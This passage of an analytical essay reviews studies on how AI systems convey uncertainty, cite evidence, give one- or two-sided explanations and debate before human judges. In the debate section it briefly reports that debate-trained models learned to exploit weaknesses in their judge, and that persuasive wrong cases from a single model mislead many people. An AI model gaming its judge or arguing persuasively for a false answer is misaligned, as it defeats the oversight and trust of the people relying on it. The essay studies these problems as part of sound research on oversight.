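A scientist who says "I'm not sure" may be able to give a numerical range, may lack the relevant figure, or may mean that experts disagree. The public probably doesn't react to all three in the same way.

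Budescu and colleagues' research on climate reports supports giving numerical ranges. Gaps and disagreements are harder, because there may be no number to print.

In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (2021), Park, Park and colleagues showed 11,145 young American adults rumours that the fact-checking site Snopes had classed as unproven. Participants rated a rumour from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), saw a randomly chosen fact-checking label or no label, and rated it again. Small graphs showed what the labels meant.

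| Label | Meaning | Belief compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed evidence | Fact-checkers' verdicts ranged all the way from true to false | About the same |
| Divided evidence | Fact-checkers split sharply between "definitely true" and "definitely false" | About the same |
| Lack of evidence | There was too little information to judge | Lower by 0.21, close to the effect of "mostly false" |

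In a study by Park and colleagues, admitting a gap in the evidence moved people towards disbelieving a rumour. "Divided evidence" did not make people more sceptical than "mixed evidence", although the researchers had predicted that it would. Their prediction was similar to a common expectation that people react worst to disagreement among experts, because it suggests that the experts don't know what they are doing.

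The experiment doesn't establish whether disagreement reduces trust in fact-checkers, because participants rated the rumours, not the fact-checkers. They might have believed a rumour as much as before while thinking less of the people who couldn't agree about it. A label with a graph is also a milder sign of disagreement than two named experts contradicting each other. But the experiment does show that readers don't automatically take a disputed claim to be false, so a model needn't hide disagreement for that reason.

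Whether it is reasonable to read "lack of evidence" as "false" depends on whether anyone would have expected to find evidence if the claim were true. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a search would find support for it 60% of the time if it were true and never if it were false. If the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 to 1, and the probability of the claim falls from 50% to 29%. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding support for a true claim, the probability would fall only to 49%.

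A reader who sees "lack of evidence" can't tell whether people looked for evidence and found none, or whether the sources don't cover the question. The label "not enough information", which the model in the windmill experiment could choose, has the same problem. Statements such as "three surveys looked for this and found nothing" or "neither document gives a figure" are slightly longer, but they let the reader judge how much the gap should count against the claim. She can also contest them, for example if she knows of a fourth survey.

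### What should a user do with the uncertainty?

Even a correct and specific statement of uncertainty can leave people unsure how to use it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant ward managers. The tool forecast how many nurses each shift would need over the next month and how many would be absent. One version showed the forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band around the line to show the range of likely values, with a note explaining that a wider band meant more uncertainty. A further version also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out.

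The researchers asked participants to pick out particular days and scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed days and wrong ones. Participants also rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7.

| Version | Days needing action | Least certain days for absences | Most certain days for care demand | Confidence in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 0.96 | Not asked | Not asked | 5.00 |
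| Line and band | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 3.94 |
| Line, band and past forecasts | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4.44 |

Participants could see which days needed action with or without the band. They were poor at reading the band, often choosing the day when it peaked rather than the day when it was widest. The band made them less confident but not noticeably better or worse at the practical task. The partial recovery in the last version was not statistically significant and may reflect practice, because everyone used that version last.

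We cannot tell whether the loss of confidence was justified. The researchers drew the uncertainty bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the bands were not calibrated, and no real shifts followed that could show whether cautious planners did better. The results are also weak evidence about other users, because all 16 participants came from one hospital. A different format might have worked better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening by Cao, Liu and Huang in which stating a model's uncertainty as a frequency helped people to adjust their reliance appropriately.

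Besides misreading the uncertainty, some participants had trouble seeing how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another, a shift planner, said that it was not much use to a planner to hear that the program was uncertain. Yet the same planner would schedule spare staff if absences on a given day were highly uncertain.

Knowing how uncertain a forecast is can change what a person should do. Suppose an extra nurse on a shift costs a ward 1 unit, and being a nurse short costs it 5. Adding the nurse is worthwhile if the chance of being short without her is above 20%, because the expected cost of being short is then more than 1. Now suppose the forecast is one absence on both Monday and Tuesday, but the chance of a second absence, which would leave the ward a nurse short, is 10% on Monday and 30% on Tuesday. The planner should add a nurse only on Tuesday, but if she saw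 only the forecast, she would treat both days alike.

Rollwagen and colleagues recommend including such advice in the display, with a suggested response when uncertainty passes a set threshold. They base this on the interviews and did not test it. Such a display would probably be easier to use than a shaded band, but its reasoning would be harder to contest unless it showed the costs behind the threshold. For example, a manager who thinks that a missing nurse costs 20 units rather than 5 should act at 5%, but she couldn't object to the assumed cost if the display didn't show it.

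Someone checking a claim also needs to know what to do next, and a confidence level alone doesn't help with that. If they read "I'm 60% sure, because neither document gives a figure for ancient woodland", they know to look for that figure.

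## Do people catch more errors when they can read the evidence?

Users who can open the documents behind an answer can check it for mistakes in a way that a hedge or a confidence percentage doesn't allow. In experiments, access to evidence has helped people judge answers, but only modestly. Many people don't open the documents, and some who do still accept wrong answers.

### Two documents, one click away

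For the windmill experiment, Warren and colleagues chose eight claims, four that the model got right and four that it got wrong. In each set of four, the model had high certainty in two verdicts and low certainty in the other two. The researchers randomly assigned the 208 participants to three groups. One saw uncertainty explanations made with CLUE, another saw verdict explanations, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty. Everyone could open both documents on the same screen and had five minutes for each claim.

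An earlier version of the task had no time limit and asked whether each claim was true or false. In a trial with three people, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added the time limit and asked instead whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. This pushed people to consider the AI's prediction, which they may hardly need when they have only two short documents to read.

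| Explanation shown | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Difference (points) | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 | 55% |
| Verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 | 57% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 | 83% |

The difference column is a simple measure of how well people told right predictions from wrong ones, and it is nearly the same in all three groups. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the predictions (p = 0.16), whether the predictions were right or wrong.

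That doesn't prove that the explanations were equally good. Participants used 109 of 276 wrong predictions with verdict explanations and 90 of 280 with uncertainty explanations. A rough 95% interval for the difference, treating every decision as independent, is about −1 to 15 percentage points. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. But people with uncertainty explanations also used fewer of the right predictions, so any real difference would mostly reflect lower trust in the predictions overall.

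### When an explanation takes the place of reading

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Seeing an explanation made people much less likely to open both documents for every claim, but they avoided about as many wrong predictions as people who didn't see one.

The explanations may have been an adequate substitute for the documents, because some of them quoted passages that refuted the model's verdict. For example, the model labelled as true the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. Its explanation cited, as support, a statement that he was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands", so a reader can reject the verdict without opening the documents.

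The verdict explanation for the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics is less transparent. Its reasoning relies on the phrase "the vast majority of brands", which an attentive reader will notice isn't all of them, but it omits the words "not all tea bags", which appear just before that phrase in the source document. Someone who reads only the explanation can object to its inference or the strength of its conclusion, but can't see what it has omitted or misquoted.

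People relied on the explanations instead of reading the evidence, but this may have done little harm here because the mid-sized model's arguments for its wrong verdicts were clumsy. A model that wrote better would have left out the sentence about the other captains. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that people may find the cherry-picking harder to spot in longer documents.

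People may also not realise how little of the evidence they have seen. Participants who saw uncertainty explanations said they based 65% of their decisions on the evidence, compared with 71% for those who saw verdict explanations and 68% for those who saw neither, although the first two groups had opened fewer documents than the third. Some may have counted the quotations in the explanations as evidence, but the model had chosen those quotations.

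Participants' ratings don't help much in deciding which explanations were worth having. On a scale from 1 to 7 for usefulness, they gave the verdict explanations 5.12, the uncertainty explanations 4.98, and the sentence that only repeated the verdict and its certainty 4.70.

### What the experiment leaves open

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. This is plausible, but every participant had access, so there was no comparison group. The result would look the same if many participants had relied on common sense and the wording of the claims, since a claim about "all tea bags" sounds suspicious whatever the documents contain.

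The choice to do more research also doesn't show whether a participant had found the mistake, felt vaguely unsure, or wanted a third document. The researchers asked people why they had declined a prediction, but the paper doesn't break down the answers. Participants declined 64% of the wrong predictions but also 27% of the right ones, so some of the 64% probably reflects general caution rather than errors they had found.

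The experiment also couldn't show whether informative uncertainty helps, because the uncertainty explanations were about certainty scores that didn't indicate which predictions were right. The scores averaged 52% for the right predictions and 57% for the wrong ones. Participants would have done better to ignore them, but they used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and only 47% of the low-certainty ones.

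The scores were also easy to misread. The windmill's 31% is too low to be the probability of the likeliest of three labels, but it makes sense if the researchers converted the entropy of the model's probabilities, u, into a percentage with a formula such as

certainty = 1 − u / ln 3

where ln 3, about 1.10, is the highest possible entropy for three labels. Suppose the model gave "false" a probability of 0.69, "true" 0.26 and "not enough information" 0.05. The entropy would be 0.76, and the certainty would be 1 − 0.76/1.10, or 31%. If the researchers used this formula, the model could have considered "false" more than twice as likely as "true" while the screen showed a figure that made the verdict look doubtful. Some participants may have turned down the right answer about windmills for that reason.

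The paper's figures on trust don't help to explain who relied on the AI, because they contradict each other. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more also used its predictions more (a correlation of 0.43), but the reported correlations within the three groups are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Correlations can be negative within groups and positive overall if the groups are very different, for example if one both trusts the system and uses it far more than the others. But these groups had similar average trust (33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50) and used similar shares of the predictions (52%, 58% and 54%). At least one set of correlations must be wrong, perhaps because of a reversed sign, and the paper gives no way to tell which.

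### Sources that most people don't open

To test whether access to evidence helps, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave it to people for some answers and not for others. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports their preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Several of the researchers had also worked on the experiment with randomly placed hedges.

Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

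| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The differences are negative because of the questions. The researchers had picked ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

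Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which a general change in trust can't explain. This is better evidence for the value of sources than the windmill experiment. The benefit was small, though, with participants getting about 53% of the questions right with sources alone, compared with 45% when they saw only Theta's answer. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68% to 77%.

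Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. People rejected wrong answers 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% of the time when they didn't. Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to spot mistakes, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

Even the people who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The researchers found that the sources tended to be accurate and relevant, but each link led to a whole web page, where a reader had to find the relevant fact and see that it conflicted with Theta's answer. Warren and colleagues suggest that people opened many more documents in the windmill experiment partly because these were extracts of a few sentences on the same screen. That seems likely, although participants also had a different task and were told to imagine that their job was to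 publish assessments. In everyday use, many answers that refer to research have no link to open.

Some of Theta's mistakes were visible without any source. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer in this way. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such an explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in the model's output, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the difference.

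Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT and let them ask it follow-up questions. One task was to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant at first judged the answer correct and noticed the error only after checking a source. The participant could follow the arithmetic but needed a fact from outside the explanation to dispute the answer.

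### Retrieved passages compared with an AI's explanation

If people miss errors mainly because they don't look at the evidence, they should catch more when they do. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what its main finding was. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers discarded responses where people appeared not to have used the material provided.

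The researchers gave one group the full article. Another group saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. The paper reports how often people judged correctly and how often they accepted an answer, and from these two figures we can work out how many errors they caught. If a is the share of right answers accepted and c is the share of wrong answers caught, then

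accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting one from the other gives c = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6. For the group with AI explanations, c is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 41%. The estimates are approximate because the 30% is an average.

| Material | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
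| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 25 |

The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different mistakes. In 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with AI explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one right answer, while people with the three paragraphs would accept about 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones. A researcher compiling data for a medical review would probably prefer the second pattern, because she can recheck an answer she rejected but has no reason to revisit a wrong answer she accepted.

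Accuracy becomes even less informative when errors are rare. If 5% of the answers were wrong, someone who accepted them all without reading anything would be 95% accurate. An explanation that discouraged checking would look excellent on such a test.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But they had prompted the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants were therefore trusting a justification that they took for an independent review. An explanation written to test the answer might have helped them more. But chatbots also tend to justify answers they have just produced, and users may mistake those justifications for independent reviews too.

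The errors were also easy to catch by reading passages. For example, one invented answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, and a reader only needed to find the right sentence to see the mistake. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. The accuracy of people with the three paragraphs was between the two, though not significantly below that of the full-article group. A short selection of passages may leave out a qualification, just as an explanation can, even if nobody chose the passages to support a particular answer.

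### Less trust, much the same text

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows more precisely which evidence supports which statement. It breaks both a model's answer and the underlying scientific papers into separate claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. These omissions are the hardest thing for users to notice on their own.

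In the study, 26 researchers did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations. In each, they questioned a model about papers and then edited a text it had written. They trusted the model significantly less when using PaperTrail, but their confidence in the edited text and their reliance on the model's wording didn't change significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the effort involved. Participants liked the detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen and they had limited time.

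This is a useful warning against treating lower trust as success, although the measure of reliance is crude. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's text into the edited version, adjusted for length. Changing "all tea bags" to "most tea bags" takes four such edits, or 0.4% of a 1,000-character text, yet it fully corrects the claim. Rewriting a correct paragraph in one's own style would count as much less reliance. So the participants may have made small but important corrections that barely affected the measure, or they may have seen the warnings and left the errors in. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in reliance.

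### What is there to verify when documents conflict?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to take an AI's advice only if it lets them verify the answer. Much of the evidence fits this. When Theta gave the right answer about Brazil, its explanation put the population at 213 million out of 440 million, and anyone can work out that this is about 48%. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study could read an AI's reasons for an answer but couldn't open the article to check them, and they missed more than half of the errors.

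Their thesis works best when the evidence settles the question. When it doesn't, a user can check an explanation successfully and still be misled. For example, one of the two documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. If a model answers "1989" and cites the second document, the user can open it and find that date. She would have to know about the first document to see that anything was wrong.

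When documents conflict, a user can still check the model's account of the evidence, even though she can't verify its answer. She can check whether the account includes the documents on both sides and quotes them correctly, whether its reason for preferring one side is true, and whether its conclusion is firmer than the evidence allows. If the account passes these checks, she still won't know the answer, but she will know why it is uncertain and can dispute how the evidence was weighed.

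One claim from Warren and colleagues' experiment shows how much this matters, even when every claim has an official answer. The claim was that the top issue for college students is the economy. Judging by the explanations, the model's verdict was "false", which the researchers counted as wrong. Evidence 1 reports a poll by Young America's Foundation, the organisation of the man who made the claim, in which the economy came first. Evidence 2 reports a survey of over 1,000 students in which 37% named the economy and 33% abortion rights. Among women, abortion rights came first with 43%.

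A participant could confirm every one of these figures and still have two opposite objections, one to the model's verdict and one to the claim. The model's explanation for its verdict of "false" is that the economy isn't the top issue for all groups of students, but the claim is about students as a whole, so that step fails. The claim is open to doubt because the 37% covers "the economy, inflation, and employment" together, while the 33% is for abortion rights alone. Separate figures might have put abortion rights first. A participant who chose more research because of the second objection would be doubting the claim, not the model's verdict, but the experiment would count her choice as resisting a wrong prediction.

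Professional fact-checkers regularly deal with such cases. In *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein studied what fact-checkers need from AI tools. According to Sun's summary of this and related research, fact-checkers want explanations that trace the evidence, show what information is missing and clarify uncertainty, not just a final label. They also need to assess how reliable the sources are and reconcile those that conflict. The explanations in the windmill experiment met some of these needs by quoting the evidence and sometimes describing what was missing. But participants could not properly assess the sources, because the researchers had withheld the sources' names to keep familiarity and bias from influencing people's judgments.

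Hiding the sources was a sensible control, but it removed one of the main grounds for preferring one document to another. Some participants wrote that they "found it difficult to fully trust" the evidence, and others tried to guess where it came from by looking at the format, the language and especially the use of statistics. Numbers made a document seem more credible even though nobody could tell who had produced them. They are a poor guide to the credibility of the student survey, where the numbers are the problem. A fact-checker would want to see the questionnaire to find out whether students could choose the economy, inflation and employment separately.

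## Do arguments on both sides help more than a case for the answer?

An explanation that argues for a model's answer tends to make people accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong. A *two-sided explanation*, which gives arguments for and against the answer, may help by supplying objections to users who couldn't think of any themselves. Experiments suggest that people who read both sides accept fewer wrong answers than people who read only the case for the answer, but they may also reject more right ones. The main experiments all used questions with known answers, so we can infer little from them about questions that the evidence leaves open.

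### Evidence without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a more radical change called *evaluative AI*. Most decision-support systems recommend something and sometimes explain why. Miller's would rule out unlikely options, suggest new ones, or both, without necessarily recommending any. The person would then pick a hypothesis and ask for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over a rival.

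The reasoning is that a recommendation leaves people little control. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) says people may then stop trusting the AI altogether or rely on it too much. Miller wants people to choose which options to explore and to rely on evidence instead of advice. For the windmill claim, such a system might offer "true", "false" and "true only of badly sited windmills", and show which passages bear on each. The system would give no verdict to contest, but a user could still object to how it had interpreted a passage.

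*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a version based on *weight of evidence*, which statisticians usually define as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A report with a ratio of 3 has a weight of ln 3, or about +1.1, and one with a ratio of 1/3 has a weight of about −1.1. The weights of independent reports add up, so the earlier file, with two supporting reports and one opposing report, has a total weight of 1.1 + 1.1 − 1.1 = 1.1. If the two supporting reports turn out to share a source, a user can cross one out and see the total drop to zero.

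In experiments with people, this approach led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than recommendations or explanations alone. It also slightly increased under-reliance compared with recommendations, as people more often passed up help they should have used.

*Visual Evaluative AI* applies the same method to skin cancer images, showing the evidence for and against different diagnoses. A dermatologist knows the rival diagnoses, but someone asking a chatbot about windmills may not think of the interpretation that makes the claim true, so she depends on the system to suggest it. Even a system that withholds its verdict can steer her by leaving out hypotheses.

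### Exam problems and an AI that was right half the time

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) kept the model's verdict and added counterarguments. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument, but most did not know enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight problems, four of which the model, DeepSeek R1, had answered correctly. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

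The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text that the model produces before its answer, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One group saw a verdict explanation, which argued that the answer was right, and the other saw a two-sided explanation.

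| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Verdict explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |

The accuracy figures are from the paper's appendix because some of the accuracy figures in the main text, such as 53.8% for the answer alone, don't match the acceptance rates.

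Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference column in their results is practically the same for reasoning traces as for two-sided explanations. They also say that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation, but the group with summaries did too. Compared with the answer alone, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, which hardly fits the description of traces as persuasive but uninformative.

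Two-sided explanations did have the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, so they may suit someone for whom a false "yes" is the costlier mistake. But the groups were small. The percentages imply 192 judgements in both the two-sided and the answer-only groups, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(0.604 × 0.396/192 + 0.531 × 0.469/192) = 0.05

or 5 points. The observed difference, 7.3 points, is less than one and a half times that, and the appendix gives it a 95% interval of −2.6 to 17.0.

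The appendix also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. It favours two-sided explanations over the answer alone (p = 0.032), but this result looks too precise. With 192 yes-or-no judgements in each group, the standard error of the regression's log odds ratio can't be smaller than √(4/192 + 4/192), or 0.20, but the published interval implies 0.15. With a standard error of 0.20, the same estimate would have a p-value of about 0.11. The regression's finding that verdict explanations led people to accept more wrong answers than two-sided ones (p = 0.017) has the same problem. The regression showed no difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and reasoning traces (p = 0.933).

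### Objections written to order

In one example from the paper of what participants saw, the model correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case for this answer worked through the calculation. The case against it listed mistakes someone might make, which were misapplying a symmetry rule, forgetting a factor of ½ or getting a sign wrong, but it didn't show that the model had made any of them.

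An attentive reader could infer that an answer is probably sound if a model looks for faults in it and finds only hypothetical ones. A less confident reader may be unsettled, especially since the instructions to DeepSeek V3 allowed 250 words for each side, whatever their merits. People who said they might solve a problem given more time were right 64.0% of the time with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the answer did worse with two-sided explanations, at 61.5% compared with 80.0%. Few judgements fell into this last category, so the difference may be chance, but invented doubts could well lead people to reject answers they know.

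As with hedges, the benefit depends on how often the model is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, two-sided explanations would lead to more accurate judgements than verdict explanations only if the model was right less than about 64% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would judge 66% of its answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 71% with verdict explanations. These numbers are only illustrations, because people would probably come to trust a better model more.

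Palod and colleagues compare their format to the contrastive explanations in a 2024 paper by Si, Goyal and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Users most need a second side when the model is convincingly wrong, and experiments in which models argue with each other have tested that case more thoroughly.

### Two models argue before a human judge

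In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides which is right. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare such debates with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, and that answer is right half the time.

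*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this question on claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views on the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the two debaters and the adviser, citing references, and participants could question them over three rounds in a session of about 11 minutes.

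*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific topics that most people know little about. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two statements about a detail, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

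| Participants | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Science, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

Accuracy rose after debates in all four groups. Sceptics gained as much from debates about COVID-19 as people with mainstream views did. But the sceptics also improved with a single adviser, so the advantage of debate over a single adviser was only 4.7 points for them, compared with 15.2 for the mainstream group. A figure caption in the paper describes the sceptics' 4.7-point advantage as significant, but the text reports that it wasn't (p = 0.2).

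In the science experiment, people who started with a false general belief improved most. They also had the most room to improve, since only a fifth of them had the detail right at first. After the debate, more than half of them still had it wrong.

In Carro and colleagues' study, 324 people across three groups read a debate and then answered again about the same detail, and their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these, 58 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 25 switched the other way. Two of the groups then discussed the debates with other participants, which did not improve accuracy further. The study's main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, is much weaker evidence that debates helped because it covers only the 92 people in the third group. That group happened to start below the level of guessing, and its final score is compatible with anything from about 47% to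 67%.

Participants' high-confidence judgements after a debate were also more often right than their judgements overall. In the groups Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 75.0% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all judgements.

According to the same paper, earlier studies of debate had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. When they had no such advantage and the judges were language models, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A debate may add little for a user with two short documents on her screen, because she can see everything the debaters can. A user with 57 sources that she won't read is more like the judges who benefited.

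### How persuasive is a false case?

In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' single-adviser sessions, the participant began with the right answer and the AI adviser argued for the wrong one, with nobody arguing against it. Participants finished with the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions. The share was 39.5% for people with mainstream views and 60.9% for sceptics.

A true case was more persuasive than a false one. When participants began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they changed their minds in 74.7% of sessions. Across all sessions, whatever their first answer, participants ended up agreeing with a right adviser 84% of the time and a wrong one 63%. So the truth has some advantage even when only one side is argued, but not enough to reliably protect people from a false case that nobody opposes.

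Those rates also limit the benefit of debate. Participants were right after 70.1% of debates. If people followed a single adviser at the same rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led to more right answers than debate did. Debate is most useful when the model is often wrong, or when a user can't tell whether it is.

A single adviser can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence with a single adviser rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Rahman and colleagues found Brier scores, for which lower is better, of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with a single adviser. Someone with no opinion who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did with a single adviser and only slightly worse than they did after reading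 debates.

People don't seem to notice when a one-sided case isn't helping them. In 83.0% of cases, Palod's participants said the verdict explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the verdict explanations after the answer existed, so any accurate description of how the first model reached it would have been luck.

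### Does the better arguer win?

The more persuasive side can win a debate even when it is wrong. Neither experiment tests this properly, because in each a single model played both debaters, so the two sides were about equally skilled. Carro and colleagues suspected that their debaters' training to be truthful would pull them towards a shared position, so they instructed each to stick to its side. A model trained to win, or one with a better case prepared for one side, might mislead people more.

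Carro and colleagues found signs that wrong views could spread more easily than right ones among their language-model judges. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. But the researchers had assigned the copies their beliefs, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The finding is also about groups of models, whereas the human participants moved towards the truth.

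Two studies of debate training had mixed results. In one, making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In the other, training on debates made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

A debater defending the correct answer may win with poor reasoning. In a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights, the debater defending the true statement said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, then argued that an American ban in 1973 "directly constrained a functioning market". Flights that began in 1976 can't show that a market was functioning in 1973. The opposing debater, writing its first turn at the same time, claimed that no aircraft could reliably fly at supersonic speeds for commercial use. A reader who knew of Concorde would reject that claim and choose the correct statement,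 perhaps without noticing the flaw in the argument for it. This would count as a success in the experiment, but anyone who repeated the argument could be challenged on the dates.

### False balance and the cost of reading

Giving each side equal space also risks false balance. In the COVID-19 experiment, participants with mainstream views abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, or about 13% of the debates they began with a right answer. With a single adviser, the figures were 22.9% and about 36%. Hearing the false side in a debate therefore led some people to give up a correct belief, but far fewer than hearing it unopposed. Still, 13% would be a serious loss compared with an adviser that was nearly always right.

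Weights of evidence can reduce this problem because they show how strongly each item counts and in which direction. A plain two-sided explanation could also help if the model were allowed to write "I found no serious objection" instead of filling 250 words. Users could then easily see when there was no good counterargument, although they would have to trust that the model had looked for one.

Arguments on both sides also take longer to read. In the science debates, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and few people would read up to 600 words to check one fact in an answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested a shorter alternative to arguing both sides. Each contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI chose one option over the one a person would probably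 have chosen, and covers only the points on which the two differ. For example, if two exercises both suit someone's abilities and equipment but one is better for building muscle, the explanation would mention only the difference in building muscle.

In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own skill at recommending exercises more than one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. A predicted alternative seemed to teach people more than a random one, though the difference was only marginally significant. Asking participants to choose first didn't significantly change how much they learned or how accurate they were, but it made them feel less competent and less in control than when the AI predicted their choice.

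This format can help someone contest an answer because it addresses the disputed step directly. A user who thinks the windmill claim is true because some windmills are badly sited needs to know why the model rejected that reading, and a general case for "false" may leave that out. However, the explanation still supports the AI's choice. If that choice is wrong, answering the user's objection in advance could make the explanation harder to resist than an ordinary one.

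### When neither side is right

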